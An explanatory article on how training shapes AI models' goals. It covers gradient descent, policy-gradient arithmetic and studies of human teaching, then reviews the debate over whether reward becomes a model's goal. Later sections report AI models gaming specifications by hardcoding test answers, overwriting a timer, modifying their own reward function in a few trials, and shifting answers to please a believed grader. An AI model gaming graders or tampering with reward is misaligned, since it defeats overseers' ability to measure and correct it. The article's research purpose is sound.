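# Common misconceptions about how training shapes the goals of AI models

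## What does training change inside a model?

Training changes a very large collection of numbers inside an AI model. Readers need some knowledge of this process to judge claims about how training gives a model its behaviour and goals. Common misconceptions include the beliefs that a model wants the reward its developers train it with, that it pursues whatever its training selected for, and that it changes because it is trying to improve. People rely on such beliefs when they predict what a model will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

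### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) use the example of telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is represented by 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The network uses its weights to multiply and add these numbers until it produces a single answer, 0 for dog or 1 for cat.

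A perceptron, the simplest building block of a neural network, multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Hanada sets both weights to 1 and the bias to −1.5, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is logical AND. With a bias of −0.5, one input of 1 is enough, which is logical OR. The perceptron's behaviour follows from three numbers, neither rule is stored in it as a statement, and changing one of those numbers changes the behaviour. Large models have far more of these numbers. The biggest of the open models that *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes has about 379 billion.

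Nobody can set billions of weights by hand. Developers instead choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples, and a computer then reduces the loss by gradient descent. For every weight, the computer calculates how the loss would respond to a slight increase, and it moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss:

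new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

Hanada compares this to looking for low ground in the dark by putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, because calculating the loss on the whole dataset every time would be slow.

Like the ball, gradient descent settles at a low point it can reach from where it started, and there may be lower points elsewhere. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. Hanada points out that if several of the dog pictures show huskies in snow, gradient descent may settle on the misleading pattern "snow means dog". On pictures where snow and dogs always appear together, a network that detects snow gives the same answers and has the same loss as one that detects dogs, so telling them apart would require pictures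 that show one without the other.

### The usual stages

A language model is a network that takes text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers usually train one in stages, each starting with the weights from the previous stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. A "mid-training" stage followed, with the same objective and about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a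 large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model on example prompts paired with good replies. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens, so the weights change to fit only the replies. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through this and later stages, responded to the same words about 2006 with two sentences that named Bush and gave his dates in office.

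In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies without a target reply to match, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the computer changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the main difference from the earlier stages is that the training data are now the model's own outputs. The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, or from an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Mellum 2's developers chose programs because each task had a clear-cut correctness check and a reward model would have added noise.

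This order is common but not universal. Mellum 2 finishes with reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from one starting model, merged their weights into a single network, and ended with a round of supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining gaps. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each.

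Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the later stages of training add. *Controllable AI* describes supervised fine-tuning as mostly drawing out and formatting abilities that pretraining has already produced. Lambert finds a similar view convincing for models that get little training after pretraining, but expects it to fail for those that receive a great deal of reinforcement learning. He puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and reports that reinforcement learning's share of processor time has grown since. The disagreement matters for any account of a model's goals because reward adjusts a network that already has many tendencies from its training on text.

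### One policy-gradient step by hand

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to apply reinforcement learning to language models. A policy turns a situation into probabilities for the possible actions, and here the policy is the network itself. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that scored above some baseline and lower the probability of the others.

The smallest possible case has two actions, A and B, and a policy with only two weights. These weights are the logits, raw scores that a standard formula converts into probabilities:

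P(A) = e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B))

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. There is no baseline yet, and the step size is 0.5. One training step goes as follows.

1. The computer draws an action at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that it draws A.
2. The scoring procedure returns a reward of 1.
3. The computer calculates how the logarithm of P(A) responds to each logit. For the logit of A the answer is 1 − P(A) = 0.5, and for the logit of B it is −P(B) = −0.5. Raising the first logit and lowering the second would therefore make A more likely.
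4. The computer multiplies both figures by the reward and by the step size, and adds the results to the logits. The logit of A becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the logit of B becomes −0.25.
5. With these logits, P(A) is 1.284 / (1.284 + 0.779), or about 0.62.

If the computer draws A again and the reward is again 1, the same calculation brings P(A) to about 0.71. The second gain is smaller because the figure in the third step, 1 − P(A), shrinks as A becomes more likely.

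This is the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Lambert writes it as the product of the step size, the reward minus a baseline, and the "eligibility", which is the figure from the third step. The baseline is a typical score, often the average of recent rewards, and developers subtract it because the updates are otherwise very noisy. Subtracting it also changes the effect of a given reward. The table shows a single step from equal logits under different conditions, always with a step size of 0.5.

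| Action drawn | Reward | Baseline | New logits (A, B) | New P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.62 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| A | −1 | 0 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.38 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125, −0.125 | 0.56 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125, −0.125 | 0.56 |

A reward of 1 raises the probability of A in one row and leaves it unchanged in another. In the last row, the computer never drew A, but A still becomes more likely because B scored below the baseline. If the developers added 1,000 to every reward and the baseline rose by the same amount, no entry would change. The everyday meaning of "reward", something good that a recipient enjoys, helps little in predicting these results.

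Training a real language model uses the same calculation on a larger scale. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, about 250,000 in the larger K2-Horizon models, and the network computes these logits from all its weights. The computer therefore has to work out how each weight affects the logits, and it averages the updates over many sampled replies, as in the batch formula in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the result to supervised learning in which the model's own actions serve as the target answers, and those that turned out well count for more.

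Suppose a model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and only one succeeds. Success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the baseline for each attempt is the average score of the other three. The successful attempt has a multiplier of 1, and each failed attempt has a multiplier of −1/3. If all four attempts fail, every multiplier is 0 and the weights don't change, so reinforcement learning of this kind can only build on what the model already does at least occasionally. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) treats a reward stuck at zero as a problem in its own right and recommends giving partial credit.

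Training also assigns credit coarsely. The usual set-up treats a whole reply as one action with one score, and Lambert notes that methods without a separate network for estimating value apply the same multiplier to every token in the reply. If a successful reply opens with a needless apology, the update makes the apology more likely along with the solution. Over many replies this effect cancels out if apologies are just as common in the failures, but a habit that is more common in successful replies will still be reinforced, even if it didn't contribute to the success.

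### Where the reward enters

In the worked example, the reward appears only in the fourth step, as a multiplier. Its sign determines which way the weights move, and its size determines how far. The policy had no access to the reward when the computer drew A, because the scoring came afterwards, and it receives no record of the reward before the next draw. The only trace of the reward is in the logits, which are now 0.25 and −0.25.

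The forum essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* illustrates this by imagining that the model is conscious. It would wake up with no memories, take some actions, fall unconscious, and wake again with no memories and slightly different inclinations. It would never encounter a reward. The essay concludes that training a dog to sit, where the dog does get a biscuit, is an inaccurate comparison for ordinary reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers have argued at length about whether a model might still end up wanting reward.

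As a reader of the essay pointed out in a comment, developers can also build systems that use the reward, or an estimate of it, when choosing an action. They can put the reward or the grader's instructions into the prompt, which the network then processes like any other text. They can train a network to estimate how much reward will follow from each action and have the system choose by those estimates, although PPO, a common policy-gradient method, uses such estimates only as a baseline during training. They can also have the system plan by generating several candidate actions, scoring each with a reward model and carrying out the best. Claims about reinforcement learning should therefore specify which kind of system they cover.

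### Objective, intention and goal

The sentence "this assistant was trained to be helpful" can mean that the developers wanted a helpful assistant, that the formula used in training gave high scores to helpful replies, or that the finished assistant aims to help people. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish these meanings, but many arguments about AI models depend on the differences between them.

The training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises by changing the model's weights, such as the loss in pretraining or the average reward in reinforcement learning. The designers' intention is what they hoped training would produce. The two rarely match exactly, and Lambert describes the reward signal in training on human preferences as at best a proxy for what people want. A model's goal, in the behavioural sense, is an outcome that its behaviour reliably steers towards across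 varied situations. Researchers therefore cannot identify a goal by reading the training code, and have to test which outcome the behaviour still produces when the situation changes. This definition of a goal implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

A thermostat shows how all three can differ. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. Training might produce a simple policy that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Now suppose, extending his example, that an engineer calculates the reward from an accurate thermometer on her desk, while the policy's only input is a sensor on the wall. The two instruments agree throughout training. Later, a colleague puts a lamp under the wall sensor, which then reads 75°F. The heater stays off, and the room cools to 60°F.

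The engineer wanted a comfortable room, and training rewarded the thermostat based on the desk thermometer's reading. The trained thermostat steers towards a reading of 70 on the wall sensor, even when the room is cold and the desk thermometer's reading would have earned no reward. Nobody is calculating rewards by this stage, but the policy stays the same because the weights remain as training left them. During training, all three outcomes occurred together, so observing the heater could not have shown which one the thermostat was steering towards.

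It is therefore invalid to argue that a model has a certain goal because its training objective rewarded that outcome, or because its designers meant it to have that goal. In the thermostat's case, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion could still be true of a different system. If the engineer had wired the desk thermometer to the policy, the thermostat would have steered towards the reading that determined its reward. Predicting this from the objective alone would have given the right answer, but only because of the wiring, which is not one of the argument's premises. A belief about training is a misconception when it rests on this inference, even if the model turns out as predicted. Finding out whether a particular model pursues its reward, or its designers' aims, requires a test in which the outcomes it might be pursuing differ.

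## Which beliefs about training recur, and who holds them?

People who infer a model's goal from its reward, or from what its designers intended, rely on a folk theory of training, an informal explanation of how it works that they seldom state. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the explanation, not the person, because researchers can hold an informal account alongside their technical knowledge. Four such beliefs recur in textbooks, forum debates, and studies of people who watch or teach a learning program.

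### Four beliefs and what they predict

The reward-wanting belief is the assumption that a model trained with reward therefore wants reward. Textbook language invites this assumption. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduces rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time". A reader who takes this literally will expect a cleaning robot to choose the reward over a clean floor if it could have only one of them. The chapter also allows a milder reading, since its purpose is to set up a mathematical problem in which "goal" means the largest expected total of reward. When it discusses the formula for that total, it describes "we", rather than the agent, as seeking to maximise it.

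The selected-goal belief is the assumption that a model pursues whatever it was selected on, or whatever its designers meant it to pursue. People who hold it in forum debates often argue that because training favours high-scoring policies, the resulting policy must be aiming at a high score. The version about designers appears in *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a study whose participants watched a simulated robot arm learn to push a box across a table. The instructions described the box as medication for a patient, and one participant thought the robot's goal was to help elderly people with duties they could not manage alone. The reward, however, depended only on the box's distance from a target, with a large bonus for delivery. If the participant were right, the arm should push the box somewhere else when the patient moves. Participants could not tell from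 the videos whether it would, because the box and the target had fixed positions.

The striving belief is that a model changes in training because it needs or tries to improve. Another participant in the same study described the arm's goal as "To improve the force, angle and direction in which it pushes the box". The researchers had made the videos from saved copies of the policy, one for every 1,000 steps of training. Each copy was fixed, so all the improvement happened between copies and the videos didn't show it. Someone who holds the striving belief would expect a model to work hardest on its weaknesses and to keep improving after training ends. But in policy-gradient training, a problem that the model fails on every attempt may produce no change in the weights.

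The reward-as-message belief is that a learner reads reward as a statement of what the teacher intends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also invites this belief by calling the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". This wording suggests that a learner will allow for a poorly chosen reward and do what the teacher meant. The same paragraph of the textbook warns against relying on that, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if it loses the game as a result.

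People who believe that a model wants reward would expect it to exploit a badly placed reward, while people who believe that a model treats reward as a message from its teacher would expect it to look for what the teacher meant and ignore the mistake.

### What the evidence covers

Controlled experiments have documented only one of these beliefs, that reward is a message. The evidence that people believe a model strives, or that it pursues its designers' aims, comes from remarks that Hilpert and colleagues collected from people watching robots learn. The evidence that people believe a model wants reward, or argue that it must pursue what training selected, consists of quoted examples and personal testimony.

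Lin's paper is a recent attempt to classify what people get wrong about language models, but it covers different topics. It describes six misconceptions, each of which starts from something true.

| Misconception | What is true | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models just predict the next token | Pretraining uses that objective | Later training and tools change what the finished system can do |
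| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns in a huge body of text | Prompts and sampling settings affect which outputs appear |
| Models only copy their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most outputs recombine patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during ordinary use | Products can store information separately and add it to later prompts |
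| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Competence at tasks is different from agency |

None of the six is about how a model acquires goals in training. The fifth comes close because it is about what fine-tuning does to the weights, and the sixth because it includes the habit of treating a model as a single subject with stable beliefs, goals and feelings. Lin advises keeping words such as "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles.

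The first misconception is about ability, but like the selected-goal belief, it involves trying to infer a finished system's properties from its training objective. Lin's counterexample is a language model that researchers connected to genomics databases. It was still predicting tokens, but it scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no new data. Lin cites user studies, including one in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and finds traces of five of the six misconceptions in the AI policies of academic publishers. This shows that the misconceptions appear in official documents, but not how many people hold them.

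### Watching a robot learn

Hilpert and colleagues wanted to know what people infer about a reinforcement learning agent when they can only watch it. Earlier research had mostly studied people who were also teaching the agent, and a teacher's expectations affect what the agent then does.

Researchers first interviewed nine people, five of them bachelor's students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. The participants thought aloud while they watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into the holes. The researchers isolated 264 statements and sorted 127 of them into four themes: the program's goals, knowledge, decision making and learning mechanisms.

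A questionnaire study followed, with 34 people recruited online. They watched three clips of the robot arm and three of a cleaning robot that had to remove dirt, avoid vases and find the exit. The clips for each robot came from early, middle and late training. After every clip, they answered an open question about each theme, which produced 816 answers. The researchers divided these into 1,105 statements, and the table shows how they sorted most of them.

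| Theme | Interviews | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | achieving the task (276), doing it better (55), learning about the environment (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | 36 | of the environment (89), of aims and consequences (86), of how to do the task (78), lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | 50 | from expected outcomes (90), from experience (65), undirected (49), no decisions (28) |
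| Learning mechanisms | 18 | from feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

Participants made many statements about goals partly because of what they were asked. The questionnaire asked what goals the robot had, and the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's brain. In the interviews, where people could talk about anything they noticed, about 9% of the statements concerned goals. The questionnaire participants had also read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards, so an answer such as "find the exit" may only repeat that description. Nobody watched a robot that was not learning for comparison. The researchers recommend that future studies check whether different coders sort the statements in the same way.

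Many of the goal statements may also be correct. A robot that reliably reaches the exit from many starting points has the goal of reaching it, in the behavioural sense. Observers erred more clearly when they added something to the goal. Hilpert and colleagues describe people who inferred that an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", when the reward did not encode safety.

There is less evidence for the striving belief. At most 68 of the 348 goal statements in the table fit it, counting all those about doing the task better or learning about the environment. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 68 mention only speed or efficiency.

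The participants' ratings of progress closely followed the robots' actual learning curves, but the participants had more trouble explaining why the robots improved. They had all read a short introduction to reinforcement learning, but the researchers found only eight cases in which someone explicitly described a machine learning mechanism.

### Teaching a virtual dog

People's stated beliefs about a learner may differ from what they assume when they teach it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied how people teach. Rewards used as reinforcement are incentives for a learner that will collect as much reward as it can, whereas rewards used as communication are a way to tell the learner which actions are correct.

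The researchers wrote a mathematical model of a learner suited to each kind of teaching. The reward-maximising learner is a standard reinforcement learner. It estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value:

value of an action = feedback now + γ × next feedback + γ² × the feedback after that + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later feedback count for less. The action-signalling learner instead uses feedback as evidence about the behaviour that the teacher has in mind:

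P(target behaviour, given the history) ∝ P(target behaviour) × P(feedback 1, given action 1 and the target) × P(feedback 2, given action 2 and the target) × …

It then takes the action that is most likely to be correct. Both formulas describe learners. The human participants were the teachers.

If the task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever, both learners end up doing the same thing. Ho and colleagues therefore used a task with several steps. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house at the top right by going up, up, right and right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which the dog must avoid.

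Suppose a teacher gives a dog +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that walks straight to the house scores 4. Another dog goes up, up and right, then down through the garden and left to its starting point. It gains 3 for the steps on the path, loses 2 for the steps in the garden and gains 1 for leaving the garden, a net gain of 2. If it then walks to the house, it scores 6 in total. If the number of steps is unlimited, it could repeat the loop forever. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The cycle is harmless if the dog is trying to work out what the teacher means, but it leads a reward-maximising dog astray. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise reward could avoid the problem by rewarding only arrival at the house or by punishing detours more heavily.

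In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers also asked each person whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback, and used the answers to judge whether the longer loops would give a dog a net reward. By this standard, 36 of the 39 created at least one loop with a net reward. The loop through the garden gave an average net reward of 1.20, on a scale where treats counted as 1. Most participants thought that a dog would accept two scoldings to get two praises, but they did not allow for a dog acting on this preference when they gave feedback.

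Fifteen participants roughly followed the communication model, rewarding correct actions and punishing incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step backwards, which neither model had predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" before the whole route. A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the slider's mix of verbal and physical feedback had affected the result. It made little difference, as 36 of 40 people created a profitable loop with only physical feedback and 35 of 40 did so with only verbal feedback.

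A sensible trainer might reward every step at first and withdraw the rewards later. To test whether people do this, the researchers had 37 people teach a single dog, which was programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After two perfect days, the dog walked the loop through the garden, and the participants' feedback still added up to an average of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average was 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This is the weakest part of the case for communication, because it shows that people do reduce their rewards over time. Ho and colleagues reply that rewards for the intermediate steps were still clearly above zero, and that anyone trying to remove the loop could easily have kept its total feedback from being positive.

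The last three experiments used dogs that really learned from the feedback. Each had 180 participants, divided among six learning programs. Two were action-signalling learners. The other four were standard reinforcement learners, some learning by trial and error and some planning ahead with a model of the grid.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path. In the first of these experiments, they taught the whole task to the action-signalling learners but to none of the standard learners, which collected rewards along the path without entering the house. The programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. All six were capable of learning the task, and did so when a simulated teacher rewarded only arrival at the house and punished detours.

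The participants did not adapt when their teaching failed. They gave the standard learners at least as much reward for intermediate steps as they gave the action-signalling learners. Standard learners also did worse when the researchers removed random exploration, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

These results count against the idea that people generally assume a trained learner wants reward. A teacher who assumed this would have looked for ways the learner could exploit the feedback, and few participants seem to have done so. Their feedback suited a learner that understands what its teacher means.

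That expectation may be reasonable for real dogs and children. Ho and colleagues think both can probably interpret feedback as communication. They never told participants that the learner was an AI system, so applying the result to people who train AI models is an extrapolation. The standard learners in the experiments also chose actions by estimating future reward, which a language model trained with policy gradients does not normally do.

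However, policy-gradient training could have the same problem. Suppose a policy sometimes takes the direct route, for a total of 4, and sometimes takes the loop first, for a total of 6. With a baseline of 5, the multiplier is −1 for the direct route and +1 for the loop. Training would make the direct route, which is the correct one, less likely, even though the policy never receives the teacher's message and needs no desire for reward.

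### Do experts hold these beliefs?

Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by accident. Someone can make this mistake without believing that a trained policy wants reward, and researchers disagree about how many experts believe that.

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes a policy but does not necessarily become what the policy pursues. He wrote that he had believed otherwise himself, even though his PhD was on reinforcement learning theory. He quoted prominent reinforcement learning texts, including Sutton and Barto's, that describe agents as learning to maximise or obtain reward. He thought many specialists were mistaken about this and not just wording it loosely.

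One commenter replied that fewer people were making this mistake than Turner thought, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Turner pointed to a well-known paper which proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. He argued that if specialists understood his point, some of them would have objected to the paper, and he had found no such objection in 15 minutes of searching. The commenter answered that the paper was compatible with Turner's point, because training on reward could produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained policy aimed at reward. Biologists can likewise say that evolution optimises for fitness without thinking that people do. Turner reread the paper, agreed that he had misunderstood part of it and provisionally withdrew his comment. He still thought that the mistake was common and that the paper missed the main point.

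Two alignment researchers who had worked on an earlier paper about the goals of trained models also objected, saying the paper already depended on this distinction. One thought most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction by then. The other admitted being surprised that some people who had read the paper still made the error.

Part of this dispute is about whether "the agent maximises reward" refers to the training algorithm or the trained policy. The phrase is a fair description of the algorithm, but the algorithm alone does not determine the policy's goal. The forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow form of Turner's claim, that running a trained policy does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise reward. It adds that the researchers who build these systems do aim to maximise reward.

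The ambiguity makes quotations poor evidence of what someone believes. Turner later cited a slide from a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as a prominent example of the mistake. A reader suggested that Bengio was describing what the training procedure searches for, but Turner was fairly sure he meant the trained policies.

The first commenter proposed avoiding the problem by asking researchers separately about the target of the algorithm and the target of the policy, and predicted that most would give broadly sensible answers. Neither side reported such a survey. Hilpert and colleagues made an exploratory comparison of participants with and without a background in reinforcement learning, and saw no major difference in which themes stood out. But the participants they describe as having that background were five bachelor's students, so the comparison reveals little about specialists.

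## Does a model trained with reward want reward?

Whether models trained with reward want reward is a separate question from how many experts believe they do. The best-known case against this belief is Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which deals mainly with policy-gradient methods. The essay makes an argument about what follows from training with reward and a prediction about what such training will produce. Later evidence bears differently on the argument and the prediction.

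### Turner's argument

In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI, which we can picture as a robot, puts rubbish in a bin. The argument has four steps.

1. The reward, which arrives only after the robot has acted, gives the computations behind the action more influence in similar situations.
2. While the robot was tidying, those computations were probably about rubbish: recognising it, reaching for it, gripping it. They did not have to include anything about reward.
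3. Training therefore strengthens computations about rubbish, and the robot can come to earn a great deal of reward without aiming at it.
4. So wanting reward is not part of what "trained with reward" means. Anyone who expects a particular robot to want reward needs a further reason.

Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but Turner saw no reason why the robot should count this in favour of pressing it, since its training had not strengthened any decisions made for the sake of reward.

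He allowed that training could make a learner want reward, depending on what was going on in the learner when it acted. If someone buys a pizza because the shop is nearby and friends are coming, the pleasure of eating it strengthens thoughts about shops and friends. If the same person buys it while thinking how rewarding it will be, the pleasure strengthens that thought, and over time the person acts more and more for reward.

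Turner also gave a test in which a system chooses between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. If it reliably takes the reward, he calls it a reward optimiser, whether or not it represents reward internally. The robot would qualify if it pressed the button and left the rubbish on the floor. Earning a lot of reward in training is not enough to qualify, because the reward then comes with finishing the task.

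Beyond the four steps, he predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. He argued that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training would strengthen other concerns first. He also argued that a robot that already aimed to keep rooms tidy could foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer tidied, and so would not press it.

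### Planning, theorems and pretraining

Some systems do choose actions by their reward. Turner accepted this for a program that searches through possible futures and scores them with the reward function itself. He and his critics disagreed about mixed cases such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches through possible moves but judges positions using a trained network's estimate of who will win. One critic argued that a long enough search reaches the ends of games, where the real result corrects the estimates, so the whole system aims at its reward and will give up pieces to get it. Turner replied that if the learned estimates mostly determine which moves the system chooses, it may be aiming at something that was only correlated with winning during training.

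A more awkward objection, from an answer in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a simple policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that does its own learning. For example, the REINFORCE rule could train two networks to choose between a left and a right lever. The first network has no input. It learns to choose the left lever, which gives a reward of 1, and it keeps choosing left if someone swaps the levers after training. The second is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and its input is the history of its own rewards. After a swap, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and then switches to the other lever, even though its weights are frozen.

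The second network steers towards reward when circumstances change, so reward is its goal in the behavioural sense. Like the thermostat whose policy received the desk thermometer's reading, it had the quantity that determined its reward as an input. The example shows that a training algorithm that does not itself pursue reward can still produce a network that does. Inferring from the algorithm that no network it trains will pursue reward is as invalid as the inference Turner attacked. The example does not settle whether a language model would behave the same way, because developers do not normally give the model its rewards as input.

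Another objection appeals to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms, under stated conditions, end up with a policy that earns as much reward as possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry using the entries for situations that can follow it. The value of a large, distant reward spreads back through the table until the policy heads for that reward from everywhere. Turner replied that if this applied to people, anyone who would find drugs extremely rewarding would have to cross the world to take them. Real learners don't explore thoroughly enough to meet the conditions, and an AI that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. The theorems also cover only how much reward a policy earns, not what it would do if getting the reward and doing the task required different actions.

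The third objection is that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner considered whether a young agent might think "if I put this away, I will get reward", so that training would strengthen the thought. He asked why it would not just as well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". This reply is somewhat convincing for a robot that learns from scratch. But a language model's pretraining includes plenty of text about reward, reinforcement learning and AI systems that chase high scores, which gives it much more reason to think about reward than about blue walls.

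### What Turner withdrew

Turner conceded this point in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He withdrew the argument from timing because he had been picturing a robot and had not understood how much a language model already knows when reinforcement learning starts. He now thought direct pursuit of reward more likely than he had in 2022, partly because pretraining affects what a model can think about. He also suggested that a model may pursue reward because it has read that clever AI systems always do and believes it is one. He thought developers could easily produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a language model to be one.

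He kept the claim that training a system with reward does not, by definition, make it want reward. He also kept a version of the prediction that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. He said he would be proved wrong if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, and also interfered with the reward signal itself.

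A wave of reports that language models "reward hack" prompted the revision, and many readers took them as a refutation of the 2022 essay. Turner replied that the term covers both gaming a specification, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, and pursuing the reward itself, such as overwriting the function that calculates it. He argued that almost all the reports were about the first kind of behaviour, and that a model can learn to hardcode answers simply because hardcoding scored well, without any representation of a grader.

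One commenter raised a harder case for the distinction, in which an AI system that had to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming, but agreed that there are borderline cases. A third thought that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, aimed at "solving the task", sometimes by methods that training had never rewarded, and that its idea of the task was closer to the score than to what people intended. This commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could.

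The o3 comment describes something between Turner's two kinds, and later work uses the term reward-seeking for it.

| Behaviour | What the model responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Whatever scored well, with or without any idea of a grader | Hardcoding the answers to a test |
| Reward-seeking | Its beliefs about what the grader rewards | Writing code in the grader's preferred style when the user wants another |
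| Reward optimisation, in Turner's sense | The reward itself, in preference to the task | Overwriting the reward function and leaving the task undone |

One model can show more than one of these. A model that seeks reward and believes the grader penalizes hardcoded answers will avoid them, and its work may look the same as that of a model that does what its developers intended.

### A first experiment on tampering

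The main experimental evidence in 2024 was Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to gradually lead the language model Claude to modify its own reward function. According to Turner, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, which is what he would have predicted.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns a much older model and only one way of pursuing reward. A model could choose every action to raise its score without ever touching the function that calculates it. Turner acknowledged that nobody had data on this. A model's written reasoning would not settle the question either. A model might write "To get higher reward, I should do X" because it uses "reward" as shorthand for doing well, because it is repeating text about AI, because it wants reward as a means to some other aim, or because it values reward itself.

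### Teaching a model false facts about its grader

An experiment published in July 2026 avoided this problem by changing what a model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor once the model is in use. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reasoned that if a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs, changing the beliefs should change the behaviour.

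The simplest way to do this is to describe the grader in the prompt, and sometimes that is enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One concluded in its written reasoning that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so siding with them was not evidence against reward-seeking.

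Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though certain facts were true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but not how AI models behave, because a model might have copied the described behavior.

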